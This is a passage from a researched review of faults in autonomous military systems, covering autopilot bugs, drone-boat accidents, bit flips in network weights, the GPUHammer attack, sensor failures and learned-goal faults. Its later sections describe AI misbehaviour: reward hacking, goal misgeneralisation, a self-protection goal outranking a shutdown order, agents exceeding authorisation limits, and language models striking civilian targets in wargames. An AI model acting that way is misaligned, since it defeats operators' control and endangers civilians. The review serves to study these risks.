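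Taylor and colleagues also put five old bugs back into the code and flew simulated missions. They found that developers often underestimated how many conditions could trigger a bug. When a report says a fault appears only in one rare situation, that may just be where one user happened to encounter it.

Wang and colleagues identified 168 drone-specific bugs among 569 bugs in the same two autopilots. They found eight causes, including wrong limits on values, misused formulas, mismatches between software and hardware, and uncorrected sensor data. Flawed support for particular hardware accounted for 17.3 per cent of these bugs. Hardware also slowed repairs. Of 25 drone-specific bugs in PX4 that took more than a week to fix, 22 involved hardware.

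Self-driving cars show a similar pattern. *A Comprehensive Study of Autonomous Vehicle Bugs* (Garcia et al., 2020) examined 499 bugs in Apollo and Autoware, two open-source driving systems. The most common causes were incorrectly implemented algorithms and incorrect configuration, both of which also occur in software without AI.

All three studies count faults that somebody noticed, reported and fixed. Liang and colleagues looked for new ones by having AI agents read the code of PX4 and ArduPilot. The agents proposed 428 possible flaws. The system set aside 235 that it could not check without real hardware and tested the other 193 in a simulator. After two experts reviewed the results, 105 previously unknown flaws remained. In 57 of them, the software mishandled the contents of a command, and in another 29, separate parts of the program held conflicting information about the current state.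 Another 11 violated the message protocol, and in the remaining eight a safeguard did not apply when it should have.

Taylor and colleagues had found only three concurrency bugs in 277, about 1 per cent, whereas conflicting state accounted for more than a quarter of the new flaws. The categories don't match exactly, since information can go stale without any clash of timing, but the gap is large. A likely reason is that people report crashes more readily than slight errors in a drone's behaviour. *Reverse Engineering and Control-Aware Security Analysis of the ArduPilot UAV Framework* (2025) reports 889 defects over four years from automated scans of ArduPilot, though this figure is hard to compare with the others. None of these counts measures how many faults a military autopilot contains, but they show that two mature programs with large communities of developers still had many undiscovered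 faults.

### The drone-boat tests of 2025

Public evidence about faults in military autonomous vehicles is thinner and comes mostly from the press. In May 2025, the US Navy was trying to launch 30 drone boats when they rejected their inputs and idled. The boats relied on Lattice, autonomy software from the American company Anduril. *When Do You Know You Are a Clown?*, a Law in Action blog post relaying Wall Street Journal reporting, describes crews towing boats to shore until nine the next morning. The Navy said it had handled the exercise safely.

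*The US Navy is building a drone fleet to take on China* (2025), a Reuters article carried by Dawn, describes two accidents that followed that summer. In one, a support boat was towing a drone boat built by BlackSea Technologies when the drone suddenly accelerated. The support boat capsized and threw its captain into the water. Weeks later, in July, a drone boat stalled during a test off California. While officials worked on a software glitch, another drone boat ran into its side and vaulted over its deck. BlackSea had built one of the boats, and its rival Saronic had built the other. Video shows the moving boat approaching at high speed and hitting a wave just before the collision, according to The Maritime Executive's *New Video Shows Rare Drone-on-Drone Boat Collision off California* (2025).

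A person with direct knowledge told Reuters that both accidents involved a combination of software failures and human error, and that communication had failed between the boats' onboard systems and outside autonomy software. That would be an interface mismatch, which is plausible when one company builds the boat and another writes the software that controls it. However, the account comes from a single unnamed source, and the Navy and both boatbuilders declined to comment. After the collision, the Pentagon paused a contract worth nearly $20 million with L3Harris, which supplied autonomy software for some of the vessels.

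A fallback can be the wrong action for the state the system is in, as with ArduPilot's crash routine. Machines often stop when they receive inputs they cannot use, which is reasonable on an empty sea but makes a boat an obstacle when other fast boats are nearby. The idle boats in May became a potential hazard to the other vessels in the exercise, and in July another boat hit a stalled one.

Anduril told Reuters that the failures reported in its products were "isolated examples" across hundreds of tests and that tests are partly meant to produce failures. The point about testing is fair, but outsiders cannot determine how reliable the products are without a full count of tests and failures.

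### Why backup programs fail together

A spare can protect a system against a broken part, but it does little against a software fault if it runs the same program. A second Patriot computer, switched on at the same moment as the first, would have drifted by the same amount. The obvious remedy is to have separate teams write separate programs for the same job. If each program fails on one input in 1,000, and the failures are independent, both should fail on only one input in a million.

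In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (1986), John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested whether separately written versions of a program fail independently. Working separately, students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program from the same specification. It read simulated radar data and decided whether to launch an interceptor at an incoming missile. Each version had to pass 200 tests before Knight and Leveson accepted it. They then ran all 27 on a million inputs.

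Six of the programs never failed, and even the worst gave the right answer more than 99 per cent of the time. Yet at least two programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, about ten times as many as expected if the programs had failed independently. On some inputs, eight programs failed.

Nobody needs to copy anybody's code for this to happen, because some inputs are simply harder than others. Suppose that one input in 100 is hard, and that each program fails on a tenth of the hard inputs and on none of the easy ones. Each program then fails on one input in 1,000, as before. But the chance that two programs fail together is

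1/100 × 1/10 × 1/10 = 1/10,000,

which is a hundred times the figure that independence would give.

In this example, the backup still makes a joint failure ten times rarer than the failure of one program, but it would be a mistake to multiply the two failure rates and use the result in a safety case. Common-cause failures can also come from the specification. If it leaves out sectors that cross north, every team that follows it will produce a gun with the same gap.

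The experiment used students and a fairly small program, so the factor of ten should not be applied to a real weapon. Its finding that separate teams and separate code are not enough to establish independence does apply, so a claim of independence needs further evidence.

### Acquisition as a cause

*Machine Failing* (Ding, 2024) argues that the way armed forces buy and develop software makes accidents more likely. In the traditional "waterfall" method, officials finalize the requirements first, and a contractor then designs, builds and tests the system in sequence. The people who will operate it mostly see it near the end, when changing the basic design is slow and expensive.

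Ding thinks this causes accidents in three ways. Controls and displays end up confusing because nobody tested them early with real crews. Developers miss weaknesses they would have found if they had known how crews would use the system. Known problems also stay in place because the design is too far along to change by the time operators report them.

Ding contrasts this with two older theories. According to normal accidents theory, accidents are inevitable in systems that are both very complex and tightly coupled, meaning that trouble in one part spreads before anyone can step in. According to research on high reliability organisations, however, some organisations run dangerous technology safely through experience, training and routinely learning from mistakes. Ding criticises both for concentrating on what happens once a system is in service. Under his theory, many accidents come from predictable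 problems that were left unsolved during development, and contractors and procurement officials share responsibility for them.

One of Ding's cases is the destroyer USS John S. McCain, which turned into the path of an oil tanker near Singapore in 2017. Ten sailors died. The ship's new steering system had touch screens in place of mechanical throttles, and its backup mode let crew members in different parts of the ship take over the steering. The designers had not consulted the Navy's specialists in how people use equipment. Crews surveyed by the Navy after the accident overwhelmingly preferred mechanical controls. Ding applies similar reasoning to the Patriot batteries that shot down friendly aircraft in 2003 and to the Aegis system on the cruiser that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988.

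Ding contrasts his other cases with the 2021 airlift from Kabul. Kessel Run, the US Air Force's software unit, had developed the planning tool in short cycles with its users. When the number of flights overloaded the tool, engineers fixed it within 12 hours with users' help. Ding admits that this was a single mission in which a software failure would have done less harm than in his other cases. All four cases are American, and he acknowledges that several causes overlap in each accident. The cases make his mechanism believable, but they can't show how much of the accident rate it explains.

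Dhahran is harder to reconcile with his argument than he allows. He argues that it was not a "normal" accident because engineers understood the cause and had a fix. It does illustrate the distance he describes between developers and users, since the project office did not know that crews were leaving their Patriots on for days. But it fits his criticism of waterfall development less well, because the Army changed the Patriot's software six times during the conflict and released a correction five days after the Israeli data arrived. If Skeel is right, one of those quick changes had also created the mismatch through an unexpected interaction between old and new code, as normal accidents theory would predict.

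## Hardware and sensor faults

A weapon depends on chips to store data, wires to carry it and sensors to supply it. These parts wear out, break and pick up interference, so a weapon can misbehave years after passing every test, even if its software is flawless.

### Permanent, intermittent and transient faults

A permanent fault stays until someone repairs or replaces the part. A motor with a burnt-out winding fails every time it is switched on, so technicians can usually find the fault on the ground. An intermittent fault comes and goes in the same part, as when a cracked solder joint opens under vibration and closes when the engine stops. A transient fault is a passing disturbance, such as a dip in voltage, that does not damage the part.

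Permanent, intermittent and transient faults can all begin with the same sudden twitch of a fin, and they can be told apart only over time. A permanent fault repeats on every attempt, an intermittent one tends to return on the same vehicle in similar conditions, and a transient one may never return.

Intermittent faults are especially frustrating for maintenance crews because the part often works on the test bench. Aviation Safety Network's *Serious incident Airbus A320-212 N347NW, Friday 14 June 1996* describes a civilian airliner whose tail stabilizer moved erratically, as it had on the previous two flights. The actuator and its motor worked normally when investigators tested them. The investigators found a defective diode, but an Airbus engineer reported that it could not explain the movements, and the official probable cause was an "undetermined intermittent fault". Three months earlier,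 another A320 had pitched unexpectedly while levelling off at 37,000 feet. The NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, cited open wiring, a break in a circuit, in that incident.

### From a particle strike to a wrong label

Cosmic rays constantly hit the upper atmosphere and produce showers of neutrons, some of which pass through aircraft and their computers. A neutron that hits an atom in a chip can release a small burst of electric charge. Memory cells store each 0 or 1 as a charge or a voltage, and a large enough burst switches a cell to the other value. Engineers call this a single event upset. The cell still works and will correctly hold the next value the program writes to it.

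Suppose the cell holds part of a weight, one of the millions of numbers that a neural network learned in training and now uses to label images. Many networks store their weights in a 16-bit format called FP16, which has one bit for the sign, five for an exponent *e* and ten for a fraction *f*. For ordinary values, the stored number is

± (1 + f/1024) × 2^(e − 15).

A weight of 0.5 has f = 0 and e = 14. The damage from a single flip depends on which bit it hits:

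| Bit flipped | New value of the weight |
|---|---|
| Lowest fraction bit | 0.5005 |
| Highest fraction bit | 0.75 |
| Sign bit | −0.5 |
| Lowest exponent bit | 1 |
| Highest exponent bit | 32,768 |

The network multiplies each weight by an input and adds up the products. With an input of 0.2, this weight normally contributes 0.1 to the sum. After the worst flip it contributes about 6,554, which is far larger than every other term. Later layers process that number like any other, and the network may give every image the same label, whether it shows a tank or a tractor. The program doesn't crash, because its arithmetic is correct for the numbers it received.

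A transient fault can leave a lasting error if it corrupts one of the model's weights. The program reads its weights for every image but does not normally rewrite them, so the corrupted weight stays until someone reloads the model. A bit flip in a stored image usually matters much less, because the next frame replaces that image.

Most bit flips have little or no effect. Some occur in memory that the program isn't using or is about to overwrite. Ten bits of a 16-bit weight belong to the fraction, and flipping most of those changes the weight only slightly. Even a noticeable change in one weight often doesn't change which label scores highest.

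### Fault-injection experiments

Researchers measure these effects by deliberately flipping bits and comparing the results with a clean run. In *From Bit-Position Sensitivity to Unequal Error Protection for DNN Inference Memory* (2026), Mubarik, Kumar and colleagues at the chipmaker AMD tested 16 models that label images, generate pictures or process language and speech. In their harshest test, they flipped the same bit in every targeted number. Flipping any one of the six lowest fraction bits in FP16 made results less than 1 per cent worse. The damage grew through the upper fraction bits and became catastrophic at the exponent. The pattern also held when bits were permanently stuck at one value.

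The effects of faults during training show a similar split. *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (2026) describes injecting faults into each of 32 bit positions during the training of a small language model. Only faults in ten positions, all of them exponent bits, had a measurable effect. Faults in four of these positions made the model worse, and faults in the other six produced "not a number", the value a computer returns when a calculation has no defined numerical result.

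Bits other than exponent bits also need protection. *Rotated Robustness* (2026) reports random bit flips in a small language model whose weights were 8-bit integers, which have no exponent. The model occasionally collapsed, and replaying the flips one at a time showed that some single flips could cause the collapse alone. The spare capacity of a large network makes such cases rare but does not rule them out.

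Published averages can also understate the worst case. *Zero Memory Overhead Approach for Protecting Vision Transformer Parameters* (2025) reports sharp drops in the accuracy of image models after flips in one or a few exponent bits, even though the experiments excluded the highest exponent bit to avoid infinite values.

### GPUHammer

The clearest measurement of the effect of a single bit flip comes from a deliberate attack. In a Rowhammer attack, a program reads certain rows of a memory chip so rapidly that charge leaks from neighbouring rows and flips their bits. Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025), in *GPUHammer*, were the first to make this work on a separate graphics processor (GPU), the kind of chip that runs most neural networks. They produced eight flips on an NVIDIA A6000 and used four of them against five well-known image-recognition models.

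Flipping the highest exponent bit of one weight cut ResNet-50's accuracy from 80.26 per cent to 0.08 per cent. Random guessing would score about 0.1 per cent, because the test has 1,000 possible labels. Two of the four flips were in fraction bits, and those left its accuracy at 80.24 per cent.

These results come from the most damaging of 50 attempts on each model, each of which flipped a bit in a different weight. But within eight attempts the attackers had on average cut the models' accuracy by more than 99 per cent. Lin and colleagues also cite earlier simulations in which almost half of a network's weights were vulnerable to such a flip. If half the weights are vulnerable in one bit out of 16, a random flip in the weights has roughly a 3 per cent chance of doing serious harm.

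The attack requires running a program on the same GPU as the model it targets, which is plausible in a shared data centre but much less plausible inside a missile. It is still relevant because a stray particle that flipped the same bit would have the same effect on the model.

The usual defence is error-correcting code (ECC) memory. A common version adds eight check bits to every 64 bits of data, which is enough to correct one flipped bit and detect two. Lin and colleagues found that ECC would stop their attack but slow machine-learning programs by 3 to 10 per cent. It is off by default on the A6000. ECC also no longer fully protects against deliberate attacks. It was enough to stop earlier versions of Rowhammer, but *GPUThor* (2026) presents a stronger form aimed at GPUs with ECC switched on. ECC still works against flips caused by stray particles in the memory it covers, but it can miss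 flips inside the processor itself.

### Processors that calculate wrongly

Some chips have manufacturing defects that make them produce wrong results even without a particle strike. When the system gives no error message, this is called silent data corruption. *On the Vulnerability of FHE Computation to Silent Data Corruption* (2026) notes that Meta, Google and Alibaba still see it in working processors and AI chips despite extensive testing.

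In *Silent Data Corruption by 10× Test Escapes Threatens Reliable Computing*, Mitra, Banerjee and colleagues at Google (2025) reported that defective chips pass manufacturing tests undetected at ten or more times the industry's target rate, across every type of computing chip in data centres. These defects are accidental, unlike changes someone makes to hardware on purpose during manufacture.

Google can find a bad processor by running the same calculation on thousands of others and comparing the answers, but a drone with one processor has no others to compare it with. A marginal defect may also cause errors only with certain data or at certain temperatures, so it can be mistaken for an intermittent fault elsewhere in the aircraft or a software bug.

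How often such errors matter depends on which effects are counted. In *Analysis of LLM Vulnerability to GPU Soft Errors*, Chai, Liu and colleagues (2026) injected faults into the instructions of a GPU running six language models, with 4,000 runs per model in their main experiment. They sorted the outcomes into no effect, silent corruption and crashes, and counted any change in the output text, even a single word, as corruption. Their corruption rate therefore does not show how often the answers were harmful. Their method also captures crashes, which experiments that alter only a model's weights largely miss.

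### The A320 recall of November 2025

A bit flip is suspected of making a civilian airliner's nose drop without any command from the pilots on 30 October 2025. The JetBlue Airbus A320 was cruising at 35,000 feet from Cancún to Newark. The autopilot stayed on and corrected the movement after four or five seconds. The aircraft lost only about 100 feet, but 18 passengers and four flight attendants suffered minor injuries, and the crew diverted to Tampa.

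Attention turned to one of the elevator aileron computers (ELACs), which move control surfaces on the tail and wings. On 28 November, Airbus (2025) announced that intense solar radiation "may corrupt data critical to the functioning of flight controls". In its alert to airlines, Airbus named one type of ELAC running software version L104, according to AeroInside's *Jetblue A320 near Tampa on Oct 30th 2025*. Airbus warned that, in the worst case, an uncommanded movement could exceed what the aircraft's structure can bear. Regulators ordered airlines to replace or modify the affected computers before the next passenger flight. About 6,000 jets were affected, more than half the global fleet, according to industry sources cited in The National's *Airbus issues major A320 recall after flight-control incident* (2025).

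*Are software upsets really a cosmic mystery?* (Daniels, 2026) explains that airliners are designed to tolerate bit flips. The landing-gear software of the Airbus A380, which Daniels worked on, kept three copies of all critical data, one of them with every bit inverted. If a particle corrupted one copy, the program could detect the mismatch and restore the value from the others. Daniels suspects that L104 added a function without such protection and that the computer's other channels did not cross-check. If so, going back to the previous version, L103+, would have removed the weakness even though the radiation stayed the same.

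If this is right, the A320 had two faults, a transient one in the hardware and a permanent one in the software, which failed to contain the first. But nobody has established that a particle caused the upset. The preliminary findings on NTSB Reports (2025), an independent archive of accident records, list the ELAC's software design only as a possible contributing factor and describe the investigation as ongoing. *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue on 30/10/2025*, a notice from the French investigation agency BEA, places the event during a probable switch from one ELAC to another and does not mention radiation. A single flipped bit leaves no mark on the chip, so the evidence may never be conclusive.

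Thompson (2026), in *The Sun Doesn't Care About Your Flight Schedule*, treats the JetBlue case as proof of the danger, but the investigators have not gone that far. Thompson also reports a University of Surrey study that gives reason for concern. It measured a solar storm in November 2025 that briefly raised radiation at flight altitude to nearly ten times normal, though this storm came after the JetBlue flight and so can't explain it. According to the study, an extreme storm could increase upsets in an aircraft's electronics from a handful an hour to thousands. A military drone at the same altitude would be exposed to the same particles.

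### How sensors fail

Sensor faults need separate treatment because even a computer that is working perfectly will act on whatever data its sensors provide. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (Possenti, Cianca and colleagues, 2026) catalogues faults in cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. It sorts them by whether they originate in hardware, the environment, calibration, software or a combination of these. For an operator, it is more useful to start with the faulty sensor's output.

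Data loss is the easiest sensor fault to notice because software can check whether data has arrived. A lidar with failing timing electronics, for example, drops frames or stops sending them.

Drift develops more slowly. As a lidar's laser ages, it loses power, and the lidar's detection range shrinks. A radar amplifier can weaken in much the same way. A weapon that once detected a vehicle at 2,000 metres may eventually detect it only at 1,500, even though nothing visibly broke and each day's data looked like the previous day's.

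A misaligned sensor measures well but points in a slightly different direction from the one the computer assumes. An error of one degree shifts the calculated position of an object 3 kilometres away by about 52 metres to the side. Misalignment can also make two good sensors disagree about an object's position, so the software may record it as two objects.

False but plausible readings are the hardest to catch because they pass checks for missing or impossible values. Radar waves that bounce off a wall or another reflective surface can produce a ghost target with a position and speed, like a real one. Pulses from another vehicle's lidar can also create false points.

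Possenti and colleagues connect their categories to two safety standards for road vehicles. ISO 26262 covers malfunctions, such as a cracked camera lens. ISO 21448 covers hazards from a system that works as built but is not good enough for the conditions it meets, such as an undamaged camera facing a low sun. Replacing that camera with an identical one would not help, so the remedy is a different kind of sensor or a rule against operating in those conditions.

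The two can combine, as when dirt on a lidar's window further shortens the range of an ageing laser. The catalogue has a separate category for such combinations because the joint effect can be worse than either fault would lead one to expect. The distinction between them also depends on someone having written down the sensor's limits. It matters more on a battlefield than on a road, because an enemy will look for smoke, glare and clutter that push a healthy sensor past those limits.

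The same team released software that simulates 94 sensor faults (41 for cameras, 27 for lidar and 26 for radar) so that developers can test their systems against them. The software reproduces the symptoms of faults, not their physical causes, and the published examples do not measure how much the faults degrade detection. The team also found that hardware faults are less well documented for radar than for the other sensors, which matters for weapons because many of them depend on radar. IFF equipment can also fail, as it did on the cruiser USS Gettysburg.

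### Two out of three

The standard protection against a failed part is to carry spares and compare them. In triple modular redundancy, three channels do the same calculation, and a voter passes on the answer that at least two of them give. If each channel works throughout a mission with probability R, and the channels fail independently, then all three work with probability R³, and exactly two work with probability 3R²(1 − R). Adding these gives the chance that the majority is right:

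R³ + 3R²(1 − R) = 3R² − 2R³.

For R = 0.99, this is 2.9403 − 1.940598 = 0.999702. A single channel would fail in one mission out of 100, and the trio in about three out of 10,000, or about 34 times less often.

Even when failures are independent, voting makes the system less reliable than a single unit if R is below 0.5, because the majority is usually wrong. The formula also leaves out failures of the voter itself. A voter that works 99.9 per cent of the time would lower the system's reliability to about 0.9987 and would cause most of the remaining failures.

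The assumption that channels fail independently is a bigger problem. Suppose that a tenth of each channel's failures come from causes that affect all three at once, such as overheating or a lost power supply. The trio then fails in about 12 missions out of 10,000, four times as often as the formula predicts. Adding more identical channels would hardly help, because common-cause failures account for about four-fifths of the total.

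Majority voting among three channels handles particle strikes well in normal conditions, because one particle usually upsets only one channel and the other two outvote it. In an extreme solar storm, a second channel could be upset before the first has recovered. Voting works poorly for identical sensors, since three identical cameras in the same fog will miss the same vehicle and the voter will detect no disagreement. Combining a camera with a radar avoids some of this problem, because fog affects radar much less. But Possenti and colleagues point out that software that combines data from several sensors can hide a fault without identifying the faulty sensor, which may then stay in service.

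### Records from military drones and ground robots

Public figures on why military vehicles fail are old. The Pentagon's *Unmanned Aerial Vehicle Reliability Study* (2003) covered American drones such as the Predator, Pioneer and Hunter. It attributed 37 per cent of failures to power and propulsion, 26 per cent to flight control, 17 per cent to human error and ground equipment, 11 per cent to communications and 9 per cent to other causes. The flight-control share includes onboard software as well as sensors and actuators, so hardware faults can't be separated from software faults in these figures.

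Ground robots failed more often. Jennifer Carlson and Robin Murphy's *How UGVs Physically Fail in the Field* (2005) combined ten studies of 15 models used by soldiers and rescue teams. The robots averaged 6 to 20 hours of use between failures. At a steady failure rate, a robot would have had a 51 to 82 per cent chance of completing a four-hour task without failing. The main cause differed between studies. Moving parts accounted for half the failures in one, and the control system for 54 per cent in another.

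The Thierauf and Scheutz study of the submarine Sentry is more recent, but Sentry is a research vehicle, not a military one. The drone and ground-robot figures suggest that physical breakdowns were a routine part of operating uncrewed military vehicles. They are much weaker evidence of how autonomous weapons behave abnormally, because people flew the older drones remotely and a stopped engine usually ends a mission without sending a weapon at the wrong target. A ghost target or a corrupted weight might never appear in such records, because the vehicle can return with every part apparently working.

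## Logic faults in goals, inference and learned judgement

A logic fault can make a system produce a wrong result even when its code runs as written and its hardware works. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) gives the example of a maintenance assistant that finds an outdated repair procedure. A language model presents the procedure as current, and a technician follows it. The repair is wrong, although no part of the system appears to have failed.

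Pan and colleagues also count a correct answer as a failure if the system reached it by unsound reasoning. Suppose a model recognises enemy trucks by the dirt track they usually use. It will score well in tests on that track, but it will also flag a farmer driving there as an enemy.

### Why autonomous machines approximate

In *Emerging Cyber-Security Issues of Autonomy and the Psychopathology of Intelligent Machines*, Atkinson (2015) argued that autonomous machines have fault modes that other automation lacks. His main reason was that they must decide what to do next without enough time, information or computing power to find the best answer.

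Suppose a drone can take any of ten actions at each step and plans 12 steps ahead. It has 10¹² possible plans, and a computer checking a million per second would need more than 11 days to check them all. A real planner therefore takes shortcuts. It looks only a few steps ahead, ignores facts that are probably irrelevant, and stops at the first plan that is good enough. Herbert Simon called decision-making under such limits bounded rationality. The shortcuts usually work, but they fail when they leave out something that matters.

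Atkinson offered this as a conjecture and ran no experiments, but some recent results fit it. *WARBENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine language models on 136 tactical problems based on real conflicts since 1945, and scored the quality of their decisions from 0 to 1. It also tested compressed versions of three small models to see how they would perform on limited hardware. Storing the weights of Llama-3.2-3B in 4 bits instead of 16 cut its average decision time from 26.8 to 17.1 seconds, still far above the 5-second target. Its decision quality fell from 0.17 to 0.10, and its rate of compliance with the law of war fell from 31.0 to 7.5 per cent. Its performance fell without any component failing, although it was a poor tactical adviser even before compression.

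### Conflicting goals and diverted attention

Atkinson's best-known example of a goal conflict is HAL 9000, the computer in the film *2001: A Space Odyssey*. HAL has a secret top-priority mission and a standing policy of protecting the crew. When the two conflict, HAL drops the policy and kills the crew. Atkinson calls this compromised intent, one of five types of goal conflict he lists. The military examples below are also invented.

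| Type | How it arises | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Compromised intent | An explicit goal clashes with a standing policy or an unstated intention | A drone with orders to hurry flies low over a hospital it would normally avoid |
| Violated defaults | The plan relies on a default value that nobody has verified | A supply robot heads for a bridge that its map lists as open |
| Unintended effects | A plan has direct effects in a new situation that the planner did not model | A vehicle lays smoke to hide itself and blinds the friendly vehicle behind it |
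| Expressed conflict | A person reports a conflict, perhaps without explaining it | An officer objects to a route, but the planner has no data that would explain why |
| Effects cascade | A side effect creates a conflict elsewhere, which may create others | A jammer protects a convoy but cuts the link that another unit needs to cancel an attack |

No practical planner is guaranteed to find every conflict in advance, because the search takes too long. Some conflicts therefore appear only during the mission, when the program has to give something up. It may drop an operator's goal that it ranks too low or calculates to be unachievable. If engineers give a battlefield robot a default goal of protecting itself, that goal could outrank an order to shut down. Atkinson stresses that such a machine might appear self-aware without being so.

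A machine's attention is the way it divides its computing resources. An alert is supposed to divert some of them, but too many alerts can leave too few for more important work. If a ship's computer needs 20 milliseconds to examine each new radar contact, a flock of birds that produces 500 contacts will occupy it for ten seconds, during which a missile flying at 300 metres per second covers three kilometres. An enemy could deliberately cause the same delay with decoys.

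### Faulty inference and stale beliefs

A machine's beliefs are the statements it stores and treats as true. Atkinson describes several ways it can reason badly from them. With too little experience of a situation, it may become too confident in a conclusion and discard new data that should have corrected it. It may also reject a true conclusion because it cannot prove it. For example, failing to prove that a truck is civilian does not show that it is military. A machine built to distrust noisy sensors may also err by giving more weight to its own inferences than to sensor data.

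Another fault is the failure to withdraw a belief that new data refute. Suppose a program labels a house as a command post because it contains a phone thought to be an enemy officer's, and labels every car that leaves the house as military. The phone then turns out to belong to a journalist. If the program corrects only the label on the house, the cars remain targets. To avoid this, it must record what each conclusion depends on and recheck the conclusion when any of that changes. It must also weigh new evidence against old, because otherwise a single bad report could make it drop a well-supported belief.

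Language models have related problems. *Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?* (2026) tests whether they revise a conclusion after its support is withdrawn. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) describes how evidence presented first can move a model's stated belief further than the same evidence presented later. In one group of models, the model with the most accurate probabilities had the largest such bias, but the effect was small, at about one deciban, or roughly the difference between 50 and 56 per cent.

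Contradictory reports do much more damage than missing information. When Li and colleagues replaced 40 per cent of the tactical information with conflicting reports, the score of the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, fell from 0.84 to 0.48. Removing the same share lowered it only to 0.74. The models tended to pick one version of events and ignore the contradiction. An enemy who can influence a system's training data may corrupt its beliefs more permanently, which is a form of malicious programming.

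### Why most alarms can be false

An accurate classifier can still mislead a system that interprets its output wrongly. Suppose a classifier catches 99 per cent of hostile tracks and wrongly flags 1 per cent of harmless ones, and that one track in 1,000 is hostile. Of 100,000 tracks, 100 are hostile, and the classifier flags 99 of them. It also flags 999 of the 99,900 harmless tracks. The share of its alarms that are right is

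99 / (99 + 999) = 0.090,

or about 9 per cent. The classifier is working exactly as its makers promised. The logic fault would be a rule that treated each alarm as 99 per cent certain, because that figure describes how often hostile tracks set off an alarm, not how often alarms are right.

The answer depends heavily on how common hostile tracks are:

| Hostile tracks | Share of alarms that are right |
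|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 9% |
| 1 in 100 | 50% |
| 1 in 10 | 92% |
| 1 in 2 | 99% |

A weapon tested on equal numbers of hostile and harmless tracks would therefore seem almost perfect, but most of its alarms on a quiet patrol would be false. Overall accuracy does not reveal the problem either. The classifier labels 99 per cent of all tracks correctly, but a program that never raised an alarm would label 99.9 per cent correctly on the same patrol.

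A second classifier with the same error rates would help a great deal if its mistakes were independent of the first's. Alarms raised by both would be correct about 91 per cent of the time. The figure would be lower if both tended to mistake the same airliners for bombers.

### Faults that emerge from groups

Some abnormal behaviour comes from a group of machines rather than from any one of them. Atkinson compares it to a traffic jam, which can form without any driver intending it. He writes that no general method can predict such behaviour, even for very simple machines, and that studying each machine separately will not reveal it. One faulty or captured machine might also set off a harmful reaction in the rest of the group.

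Pan and colleagues review more recent experiments with groups of AI agents. Agents that ran on the same model often failed together, like the separately written programs in Knight and Leveson's experiment. In some hierarchies, agents broke their authorisation limits more often as tasks passed through more levels of delegation, even when they completed more of the work. A test that measured only completed tasks would have shown an improvement. Agents can also exceed their limits in the real world, as in the July 2026 intrusion by OpenAI's agents.

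### Stand-in objectives and wrongly learned goals

Many newer systems learn their behaviour from examples or rewards, which gives them further ways to go wrong. *Technical Risks of (Lethal) Autonomous Weapons Systems* (Colijn and Podar, 2025) illustrates these with invented scenarios. The closest experiments differ from these scenarios in important ways.

The simplest problem arises when the world stops resembling the training data. Colijn and Podar note that a long war changes the places where a system operates, and armies may change their uniforms. A model can then lose accuracy even though the model itself is unchanged. In tests by Li and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.94 on problems in open country and 0.80 in cities, while DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 0.85 and 0.64. The researchers suspect that the models do best in conventional wars between states because their training texts describe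 such wars so fully. City fighting may also be harder in itself, and the study compared the models only with one another, not with human officers.

A system may also pursue a measurable stand-in for the real objective, a behaviour researchers call reward hacking. In one of Colijn and Podar's scenarios, commanders want less enemy activity and tell a weapon to minimise the sound of gunfire. It attacks construction sites and fireworks, because destroying them also reduces noise.

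Li and colleagues saw a similar substitution when they removed information from their problems. Once more than 40 per cent was missing, models often based the whole decision on whatever simple numbers were left, for example by comparing troop counts. They did not reliably become more cautious or ask for clarification. Claude Opus 4.6's score fell from 0.74 with 40 per cent missing to 0.52 with 60 per cent missing. Unlike the weapon in the scenario, these models had not been told to optimise a number. They used one when they had nothing better, so a carefully written objective would not necessarily have prevented the problem.

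A system can also learn the wrong goal from a correct reward, which researchers call goal misgeneralisation. In the standard example, from the video game CoinRun, researchers rewarded a program only for collecting a coin, which was normally at the end of the level (*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, 2025). When they moved the coin, the program ignored it and ran to the end. *Institutional AI* (2026) describes another game, in which programs trained with twice as many chests as keys learned to collect every key. They still did so when keys outnumbered chests and half of the keys were useless.

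Colijn and Podar imagine a surveillance drone that is meant to track enemy movements but starts following aid convoys. This could happen if every column of trucks in its training had belonged to the enemy. The drone would still fly well, keep its camera steady and lose no targets. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that programs trained by reward can remain coherent and goal-directed in unfamiliar conditions. A wrongly learned goal is therefore harder to notice than a breakdown, because competent behaviour gives observers little reason to suspect a fault.

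The training method can contribute to wrong goals. Suppose the coin is somewhere other than the end in only one level out of 1,000. A program that always runs to the end loses at most 0.1 per cent of its average reward, so training for the best average barely corrects it. Training can instead focus on levels with high regret, the gap between the program's reward and the best possible one. The rare levels then count heavily, because the program does very badly in them. In experiments with simple grid-based games, *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) found that a standard method produced wrong goals, while methods based on regret were more resistant, though not perfect. Grid games are very different from aerial surveillance, but the drone's training could fail for the same reason if aid convoys were rare in its data.

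### Language models in military simulations

Armed forces are exploring language models as planning aids, so researchers have tested them in wargames. The first prominent study, *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Schneider and colleagues, 2024), had models play the leaders of eight nations over 14 simulated days. All five models escalated in some form, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons.

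*Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) adapted this design to study targeting. In each simulation, one model ran all six nations, and each nation chose up to three actions per turn from a list of 30, for 14 turns. Drinkall ran 30 simulations with each of three models. The table gives the share of simulations with at least one strike on a purely civilian target, and the average number of such strikes per simulation.

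| Model | Simulations with a civilian strike | Civilian strikes | Strikes on dual-use targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.1 | 67% | 3.47 | 17.43 |
| GPT-4o | about 33% | 1.50 | 16.83 |
| Gemini-2.5 | 17% | 0.90 | 14.77 |

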